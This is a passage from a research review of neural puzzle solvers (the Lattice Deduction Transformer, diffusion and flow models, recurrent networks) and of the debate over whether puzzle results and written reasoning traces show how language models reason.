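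Running every puzzle 128 times for 64 rounds takes a lot of computation, and most puzzles don't need it. In a test on a smaller set of Sudokus, the network could stop when one of its outputs predicted that the answer was correct. With one run of up to 1,024 rounds per puzzle, it used an average of 59 rounds and solved 95.3% of the puzzles, compared with 96.1% when it always ran all 1,024.

### Storing candidate sets in the Lattice Deduction Transformer

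The internal states of these solvers are hard to interpret. Davis and colleagues designed the Lattice Deduction Transformer to store a state that is much easier to read, the set of candidate digits for each cell. For a 9×9 grid, the state records whether each of the 81 × 9 = 729 cell-and-digit pairs is still possible. A lattice is a mathematical structure that here orders these states from less information to more. Within an attempt, the state can lose candidates but never regain them.

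A perfect deduction step would keep a digit in a cell only if some solution that fits the current state has that digit there. Davis and colleagues write this as

D(a) = α(γ(a) ∩ S)

where a is the current state, γ(a) is the set of all grids that its candidates allow, and S is the set of solutions to the puzzle. The function α turns the surviving grids back into a candidate set for each cell. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so a perfect step would solve it immediately. After a wrong guess, no solution would survive and every cell would be empty.

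The network learns to approximate this step. It runs four layers 16 times, then outputs a probability that each candidate is still possible, a score for each digit, and a probability that the state contains a conflict. A program around the network uses these outputs as follows:

1. **Eliminate.** It removes every candidate with a probability below 10%.
2. **Check for a conflict.** If a cell has no candidates left, or the network puts the probability of a conflict above 60%, the attempt starts again from the original puzzle.
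3. **Accept.** If every cell has exactly one candidate and there is no conflict, it returns the grid.
4. **Guess.** Otherwise, it picks a random cell that still has several candidates, fills in the digit with the highest score, and goes back to step 1.

In the 4×4 Sudoku from the first section, the top-left cell starts with the candidates 1, 2 and 3. A well-trained network would remove 1 and 3 without guessing. If it failed to remove 1 and the program guessed that digit, the network should flag a conflict in the next step, because the cell diagonally below would have no candidates left.

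The program runs 64 attempts at once and moves each forward one step per search round. To make the attempts differ, it randomly rotates or reflects the grid and renames the digits before each step, then reverses the changes.

In training, the network learns from the states its own search reaches, and the known solution shows which candidates should remain. Wrongly eliminating a digit carries eight times the penalty of wrongly keeping one, because an eliminated digit can't be restored during that attempt. In a shorter training run, a network with equal penalties solved 25.6% of puzzles, compared with 99.9% for the standard version.

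#### Results on Sudoku-Extreme

| Model | Parameters | Solved | Wrong answers | Computation per puzzle, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.4% | 44.6% | 0.22 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 79.5% | 20.5% | 0.41 |
| *Equilibrium Reasoners* | 5 million | 99.8% | Not reported | 210 |
| Lattice Deduction Transformer | 800,000 | 99.988% | 0.0003% | 1.5 |

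The lattice model's score is the average of three training runs, each tested on all 422,786 puzzles with up to 1,000 search rounds. The model gave 4 wrong answers in about 1.27 million attempts. In every other failure, it ran out of rounds and gave no answer. With 10,000 rounds, it solved 99.999% of the puzzles. Davis and colleagues tested released versions of the two earlier models on 10,000 of the puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model they used was a public reproduction, which may be why it scored below the published 87.4%.

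The lattice model used about four to seven times as much computation per puzzle as the two earlier models. The extra computation probably does not explain the gap, because running the earlier models for eight times as many rounds raised their scores by only five to eight points in Freinschlag and colleagues' tests.

Most of the lattice model's solutions involved guessing. The first deduction step alone finished 10.9% of the puzzles. Longer training improved the deductions, which reduced the guessing. As training increased from 1,000 to 4,000 steps, the median number of network runs needed fell from 1,142 to 162, assuming the attempts ran one after another.

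Davis and colleagues also trained 15 copies of the network and accepted an answer only when three copies agreed. This method solved every test puzzle, but agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On three puzzles, two or three copies returned the same wrong grid.

#### Why it guesses at random and starts again

Two rules usually recommended for Sudoku programs made the lattice model worse: guessing in the cell with the fewest candidates, and going back to the last guess after a contradiction. A network trained for half as long solved 99.9% of puzzles with its normal method, but 96.0% when it chose the cell with the fewest candidates. Much of the loss disappeared when the program sampled the digit instead of always choosing the one with the highest score, probably because random choices kept the parallel attempts from making the same guesses.

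Going back only to the last guess reduced the solve rate to 79.5%, partly because the program could make the same wrong guess again. When it also crossed out the digit that had failed, the rate recovered to 99.0%. Starting over also restores any correct digits the network eliminated by mistake earlier in the attempt. It takes little extra work when deduction is strong, because each new attempt needs only a few lucky guesses.

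The best form of backtracking returned to a random earlier guess and ruled out the digit that had failed. It solved as many puzzles as starting over, with about a fifth fewer network runs per solution.

When Davis and colleagues let the network carry forward its hidden numbers as well as the candidate sets, as the Tiny Recursive Model does, the solve rate fell from 98.4% to 71.6%. This may be because they didn't train the network across several steps at once.

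#### The same network with and without search

The clearest test of how much search contributes uses Snowflake Sudoku, the variant made of hexagons. Davis and colleagues tested the trained network both with the full search procedure above and in one shot, where the network ran once and the program took the highest-scoring digit for each cell.

| Hexagons in training | Hexagons in test | Solved in one shot | Solved with search | Wrong with search |
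|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 95.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 6 to 8 | 9 or 10 | 78.9% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 to 6 | 7 to 10 | 54.0% | 77.2% | 15.8% |

In the middle row, search solved nearly all of the larger puzzles that the network couldn't solve in one shot. The difference was greatest on puzzles where a simple solver needs at least eight guesses. The network solved 63.2% of these in one shot and 98.5% with search. Both methods used the same trained weights, so the gain came from the extra computation and how the program used it. A network trained only to give direct answers solved 78.4%, almost the same as the lattice network in one shot.

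The last row shows that this works less well on puzzles larger than those used in training. A network trained on puzzles with 4 to 6 hexagons solved 50.0% of puzzles with 10 when it used search, and gave wrong answers to 30.9%. It could no longer recognise many wrong grids as wrong, so the search accepted them.

#### Why it abstains on Sudoku but not on mazes

The lattice model can abstain because its conflict detector rejects wrong grids. When Davis and colleagues removed the detector, leaving only the test for empty cells, the model returned wrong grids for 300 of 409 puzzles and never abstained. The network isn't given the rules of Sudoku, so it has to learn from examples to recognize a conflict. A quarter of its training puzzles therefore start with some wrong digits filled in. When trained without these wrong digits or the correct hints given in other training puzzles, the network returned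 59 wrong answers in 84,500 attempts, while the standard version returned none on the same puzzles.

Lowering the detector's threshold from 60% to 50% made it stop too many good attempts, and the model solved only 72.7% of puzzles in the allowed rounds. At 80%, the detector let through 36 wrong grids.

A larger version with 1.8 million parameters solved 99.8% of Maze-Hard. Most of its failures were wrong answers rather than abstentions. Across six test runs with two kinds of training, it gave 33 wrong answers and ran out of rounds three times. In 31 of the wrong answers, the route reached the goal but was too long. In 22 of these, it was too long by two steps, the smallest excess possible on a grid.

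A wrong Sudoku solution always breaks a rule, but a route that is slightly too long breaks none, so the detector has no contradiction to find.

Mazes also complicate training, because one maze can have millions of shortest routes. If the training data include only one, training penalises the network for choosing others that are just as good. Davis and colleagues sampled up to 512 shortest routes per maze and counted a cell as possible if it lay on any sampled route that fitted the current state. This raised the solve rate from 99.0% to 99.8%.

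A maze can have more than one shortest route, so scores depend on which routes count as correct. Davis and colleagues retrained the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on mazes, and it solved 84.6% when any shortest route counted but only 16.7% when the route had to match the stored one. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 91.9% and 84.5% on the same two measures. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test mazes to pick each model's best training checkpoint.

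### How diffusion models fill and revise a grid

A masked diffusion model can fill the cells in any order, but under the standard procedure it can't change a digit once it's filled in. To revise an answer, it needs a rule for hiding filled cells again, such as hiding the ones with the lowest confidence.

Bai, Izermine and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models*, compared these methods with a flow model, which keeps a mixture of possible digits in every cell until the end. The model starts from random noise at time t = 0 and finishes at t = 1. Its state Z changes according to

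dZ/dt = (P − Z) / (1 − t)

where P contains the network's current probabilities for each digit. With four equal steps, the state moves a quarter of the way towards the first prediction, a third of the way towards the second, half of the way towards the third, and all the way to the fourth. An early favourite can therefore lose its lead at any step.

The models in the table all have about 87 million parameters. The entries are percentages of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved.

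| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 16 steps | 64 steps | 512 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, standard | 19.1 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 49.2 |
| Masked, most certain cells first, no revision | 19.2 | 33.5 | 51.2 | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| Masked, revising low-confidence cells | 19.2 | 26.5 | 47.6 | 60.2 | 62.2 |
| Flow | 21.0 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 43.9 | 45.5 |

A good order matters most when there are few steps. With 64 steps or more, revising uncertain cells works better, reaching 62.3% at 256 steps, the best result in the comparison. The flow model improves quickly but does not improve beyond 16 steps.

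The same pattern appeared on 20×20 mazes. With two steps, the flow model solved 88.1% of the mazes and the best alternative solved 62.4%. With 512 steps, the flow model solved 92.9%, while the masked model that revised low-confidence cells solved 99.1%.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the flow model uses the alternatives it keeps. They stopped it partway through some Sudokus and looked at cells where it ranked the correct digit second. When they deleted every digit except the top-ranked one, the model corrected fewer of these cells. Deleting only the digits that the visible clues already ruled out made little difference, so the runner-up digits affected the final answer.

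The best diffusion result is well below the lattice model's. One likely reason is that low confidence is a poor substitute for detecting a conflict. If the diffusion model is confident about a wrong digit, it may leave that digit in place and keep changing correct ones around it.

### Networks that know only one puzzle

These networks have a different task from GPT-6 Astra, so a direct comparison is misleading. A recurrent solver learns one kind of puzzle from thousands or millions of altered examples, while a language model has to work from a description of the rules. The results show that a small network can learn to revise its answers, but are weak evidence that it can reason about anything else.

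Freinschlag and colleagues tested this by giving 4×4 Sudokus to networks trained on 9×9 ones. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model solved none of the 288 grids. They filled 29% and 46% of the blanks correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four digits. By contrast, GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model, solved every 4×4 grid but only about 22% of the 9×9 puzzles it tried. Freinschlag and colleagues conclude that the two recurrent models hadn't learned the rules of Sudoku. The models had learned enough to solve most 9×9 grids, but what they learned didn't transfer to 4×4 grids.

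Part of the problem is that these earlier networks learn a separate set of numbers for each digit, although the digits in a Sudoku are interchangeable. Swapping the 3s and 7s in a puzzle swaps them in its solution. The networks have to learn this from altered copies of the puzzles, and they have no way to represent a digit, such as 10, that wasn't in their training data.

Freinschlag and colleagues built the symmetry into their symbol-equivariant model. It gives every digit the same initial values and keeps a separate state for each pair of cell and digit. Each layer exchanges information first between cells, then between digits. This design guarantees that renaming the digits in a puzzle renames them in the answer and changes nothing else.

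This model has 2 million parameters and solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, or 98.8% when run for 128 rounds. After the same training on 9×9 puzzles, it also solved 95.5% of the 4×4 grids. It solved none of the 216 puzzles at 16×16 or the 42 at 25×25, but it correctly filled 52% and 31% of their blanks, respectively, far more than guessing would.

ARC-AGI is a harder test of generality, because each task has its own rule. With two tries per task, the three recurrent models did similarly:

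| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Symbol-equivariant model | 45.3% | 7.1% |

Even these scores overstate how well the models can pick up a new rule. Their training data included the worked examples from the test tasks, and each task had its own label, represented by numbers learned in training. The models therefore learned the rules by adjusting their weights, whereas a language model can work from examples it first sees when it answers.

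The lattice model did worse when Davis and colleagues applied it to ARC-AGI with few changes. It solved about 36% of the tasks, and search didn't help. The conflict detector was unreliable, so the search couldn't separate good guesses from bad ones. In Sudoku, the detector can learn one set of rules that applies to every puzzle, but in ARC-AGI it would need the rule of each new task before it could detect a conflict. Davis and colleagues suggest that the model may need to search through programs that could produce the answer, instead of through the answer's cells.

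## Do puzzle results show how a model reasons?

A puzzle score shows how often a model reaches a correct answer, but gives much less evidence of how it got there. A model can fail a long puzzle because of small slips in a method it can otherwise carry out. A model's written reasoning can improve its answers without describing how it found them. A model that does well on one kind of puzzle can fail when the size or layout changes.

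### Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument from puzzle failures comes from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
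- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping forwards.
- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. An actor can't be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

The main experiment compared pairs of related models with and without long reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. As their accuracy approached zero, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

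Two other results seemed to count against the models. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing examples are rarer on the web. They conclude that these models haven't developed problem-solving skills that generalise. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the results as further evidence that language models can't reason reliably beyond what they saw in training.

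### Impossible puzzles, long answers and programs

The first widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its clearest point is that the Apple team counted as failures River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The revised version of the Apple paper drops these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues respond that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards anyway.

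Lawsen also argued that Tower of Hanoi solutions are too long to write out. At ten tokens a move, though, 64,000 tokens is enough for a 12-disc solution, and the models failed on much smaller puzzles. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, too early for the token limit to explain it.

A related explanation is that models avoid writing long answers. Lawsen quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, it wrote early on that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and looked for another approach. This could explain much of the drop in tokens on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. GPT-5 also wrote less on harder Dominosa and Galaxies puzzles, but the answers to those are short, so this explanation fits them less well.

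Lawsen then changed the form of the answer, asking for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This suggests the models knew the method, but it is in many textbooks, so reproducing it is weak evidence that a model could have worked it out. Shojaee and colleagues compare allowing programs to letting a student use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answers and wants to test understanding.

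A model may also have a correct program without being able to carry it out. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two small reasoning models that had just completed a step by running code. The models could still see the program and its output but could not run anything more. Accuracy stayed below 1%, even when the models could revise their answers.

### How small errors can look like a collapse

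Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, which suggests that long answers are not the whole problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four discs on. They rarely broke a rule, but often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

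Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output length was only part of the problem. But mistakes still add up when each request is short. An eight-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least 255 moves, or 51 requests at five moves each. A model with a 98% chance of getting each request right would solve the puzzle only 36% of the time.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that the collapse comes from errors of this kind. They asked three reasoning models for the first c moves of a ten-disc puzzle and gave them a simple rule for finding each move. They labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, even though the models only had to follow the rule.

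In their account, a transformer directs its attention slightly wrongly at each step. These errors tend to push in the same direction, so they grow with the length of the task, and the model outputs a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length c, a noise rate r, and the number of directions q in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2, their formula reduces to

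a = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a smooth formula can produce a sudden drop. The table uses an invented noise rate, r = 1/127², to show the shape of the curve.

| Discs | Moves | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 63% |
| 8 | 255 | 22% |
| 9 | 511 | 6% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted well in nearly every case. It failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro used its own method to add long numbers, but fitted well once the prompt specified a method. A good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, because other processes could produce similar curves. The formula also doesn't obviously explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10 discs.

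Random token choice is a less likely cause. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with sampling turned off, so that it always picked the most probable token. It solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% with sampling on.

Some researchers use the shape of the drop in accuracy to diagnose how a model reasons, but a sharp drop can't show whether the model is following an algorithm or matching patterns. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still fell steeply beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%. The paper proposed that a model following a real algorithm should get worse gradually, while one matching patterns should collapse abruptly. However, the table above shows an abrupt collapse in a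 solver that follows the right method with a little noise, and the paper also notes that small errors at each step compound into a sharp collapse.

A more informative test would identify which part of a step went wrong. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and has it write both the move and the resulting position. A program can then check whether the model chose the wrong move, or chose the right move but updated the board incorrectly.

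Models can avoid the collapse if a program organises the task. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided Tower of Hanoi into small steps and completed more than a million of them, about the number 20 discs require, without a mistake. This shows language models can take individual steps very reliably, but it is weaker evidence that one could plan and write out the whole solution alone.

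### Which of these puzzles require search?

Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of trial and error because a solver that knows the standard method never has to choose between candidate moves. Lawsen describes each move as trivial to determine. The puzzle mainly tests whether a model can follow a procedure for hundreds of steps. This ability is useful, and Shojaee and colleagues count it as part of reasoning, but a model without it might still search well on a puzzle with a short solution.

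River Crossing is more revealing because some versions need search and others don't. With a boat for four, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Every actor is always with their own agent, so this never breaks a rule. With a boat for three, there is no such easy pattern, and for four or five pairs the solver has to find one of very few sequences that work.

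Gemini 2.5 Pro's results followed this difference. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' tests, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where it also used many more tokens. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the 11-move puzzle that the models in the Apple study had failed. Each version had only ten trials, but the results suggest that the earlier failures don't reflect a fixed limit of language models.

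The model also can't have solved the 100-pair puzzle by trying every possibility, because 200 people can be split between two banks in about 10⁶⁰ ways. It must have found the ferrying pattern or memorized it.

### Can written reasoning be wrong and still help?

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text such as "this route is blocked, so I'll go back" describes how a model found its answer. The test used search logs, which a program can check line by line.

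They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each 30×30. For one set of models, as in Searchformer, the training text for each maze contained an A* log followed by the route. For a second set, they shuffled the logs, so each maze had its correct route but a log from a different maze. They trained a third set on the routes alone.

Some models were trained on tree-like mazes, which have no loops, and others on grids with randomly placed walls. The last column below gives results on cave-like mazes, which none of the models were trained on. Any valid route to the goal counted as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest.

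| Training mazes | Log in training | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-like | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Tree-like | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Tree-like | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | From another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Training on logs from the wrong maze helped models at least as much as training on correct logs, and sometimes far more. Models trained on the wrong logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given, but they usually found a route.

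Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes raised the solve rate of the model trained on random walls with correct logs from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share is a strict measure, because one bad line makes a log of thousands of tokens invalid, even though the log could still have guided the model to the goal. The shuffled logs are better evidence because they were unrelated to the maze.

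Log length wasn't a reliable sign of effort either. The model trained on tree-like mazes wrote longer logs on those mazes when A* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was 0.02 on mazes with random walls.

The experiment shows that text can improve a model's answers without describing a search for them. The model trained without logs solved only 10.0% of the tree-like mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than meaning. As they shuffled a larger share of the logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered. Another possibility is that the extra tokens let the network do more computation, as blank tokens do in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof. Meaningless filler didn't help in the rotation task, but that task has to be done one step at a time, while a network can explore many parts of a maze at once.

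It is less clear how much this applies to large general models. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B gave broadly similar results, so the effect isn't limited to networks trained from scratch. But that model also learned to write A* logs for one task, whereas a general model learns from huge amounts of human writing, in which the steps of an argument usually bear on its conclusion.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary written reasoning affects the answer. In an experiment by Feng, Kempe and colleagues, deleting a failed branch from a model's text raised the model's accuracy. On MazeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a route based on its miscounted copy of the maze. In both cases the model was using what it had written, although the text may have left out part of the process.

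*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) draws on the maze experiments to argue against treating the text a model writes before its answer as thinking. The experiments are a good reason to check readable text before relying on it as an explanation, but they don't show that the text never reflects the model's calculation.

Even when the text does matter, reading it can give the wrong idea of what caused a failure. *TopoBench* (2026) had a language model label the mistakes in written reasoning on grid puzzles, then inserted each kind of mistake into correct but unfinished solutions to measure the damage. The rarest kind did disproportionate harm, so counting mistakes was a poor guide to which ones mattered.

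### Do chess explanations match the chosen moves?

In chess, a model can give a fluent reason for a move that it chose for some other reason, or for no good reason. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) looked for a link between models' explanations and their moves, using 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. A model chose a move and explained it. Parfenova removed every direct mention of the move from the explanation, then had either the same model or a different one guess the move from the position and the remaining text. An explanation that gives real reasons for a move should make the move easier to guess.

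GPT-4.1-mini guessed 38% to 40% of its own moves this way. Two other models guessed only 6% to 10% of them. A smaller test on 50 puzzles shows how much of this came from the explanations:

| What the guessing model saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation, moves removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |
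| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |

After the moves were removed, the explanations added so little that the difference could be due to chance. They also gave more information about the move the model had chosen than about the correct one. In pawn endings, the chosen move was much easier to guess when the explanation mentioned a typical idea, such as promoting a pawn (55%, compared with 26%), but it was hardly more likely to be correct (14%, compared with 11%).

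The explanations could still influence a model. When Qwen2.5-32B ranked all the legal moves, the correct move was in its top three on 42% of chess puzzles. Adding a short, plausible explanation from an unrelated puzzle cut this to 26%.

These results apply to weak players. GPT-4.1-mini found the correct move only 8% of the time, and about half its moves were illegal, so its explanations may have contained few sound reasons to find. The guessing models often failed to name any move, and a strong human player might have learned more from the same text. The explanations also justified a move already chosen, and may differ from the long reasoning that a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol writes before choosing. A more direct test of that reasoning would change one step partway through, such as the opponent's best reply, and check whether the final move changes to match.

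### Does puzzle skill carry over to other tasks?

Training a model to check its work on Sudoku might also make it more careful in mathematics. To find out, researchers need to train one copy of a model on puzzles and another on an equal amount of different material, then give both the same tests in mathematics and programming. Comparing finished models can't settle the question, because a model that is better at both Sudoku and mathematics may just be larger or better trained overall.

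Utsho and colleagues report that gains on one family of puzzles don't carry over to others. Their evidence comes from models that had already been trained, so it can't show how training on one puzzle affects performance on another. There is better evidence for transfer from mathematics to puzzles. In Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematical texts with plenty of checking and backtracking prepared Llama to improve at Countdown. So a habit of reasoning can carry over from one subject to another, at least when reinforcement learning on the new task follows. The experiment doesn't establish that practice on puzzles improves performance in mathematics or code.

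Transfer often fails even between much more similar puzzles. The model that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on tree-like mazes with correct A* logs solved no cave-like mazes, although the grid size and rules were the same. In another test, a model solved 67.8% of mazes of the difficulty it had trained on but only 16.2% of the hardest ones. A* works on any maze, so the networks had learned something narrower than the algorithm. Recurrent solvers trained on 9×9 Sudoku similarly had trouble with 4×4 grids.

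Researchers also need to rule out memorised answers. Srivastava and colleagues generate new puzzles for every test, from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities per task, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a given puzzle before. It may still have learned a method from similar puzzles, but they regard that as real learning. Scores can also depend on tools. In their tests, removing tools lowered overall accuracy by 16.81% for GPT-5 and 43.95% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

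New puzzles with familiar rules test whether a model has a working method. Puzzles with changed rules, like those in Sudoku-Bench, also test whether it can adapt that method or find another, so solving them is better evidence of general skill.

### Is trying every possibility a form of reasoning?

Some people think a model that lists routes until one works is using brute force and doesn't understand the maze. The objection has some merit, because exhaustive search doesn't require knowing why an answer is right, and it soon becomes impossible as puzzles grow. On the Sudoku-Bench puzzle *Ascension*, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the deduction that a human expert found, then guessed its way to a wrong answer. Shojaee and colleagues make a related point about tools with the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding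 the language. Someone could say the same of a model that searches by following a procedure in text.

However, people also reason by trying cases and ruling them out, and mathematicians accept proofs that work this way. Sometimes a solver has to use this method, as when showing that a maze has no route. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) treats reasoning as a kind of search, which involves exploring systematically and dropping bad moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues likewise describe reasoning models as searchers shaped by reinforcement learning.

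Part of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Utsho and colleagues define it as producing a sequence of valid steps from the start to the goal. Under that definition, Norvig's short Sudoku program reasons almost perfectly. Anyone who finds this absurd thinks reasoning also requires insight into the problem.

The two standards also lead to opposite complaints. Shojaee and colleagues fault models for failing to carry out a known algorithm exactly, while critics of brute force are unimpressed when a model succeeds. A model can be reliable without having insight, and vice versa.

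Researchers can measure insight to some extent by counting how many candidates a solver tries. The 4×4 Sudoku from the first section has 262,144 possible fillings, but a solver that deduces each digit needs nine steps and no guesses. A model that fills it without a wrong guess has either used the structure of the puzzle or been very lucky. For larger puzzles, researchers could compare two versions of the same size, only one of which has a shortcut. A model that only enumerates would need about as many tokens for both, while one that uses the shortcut would need far fewer for the version that has it.
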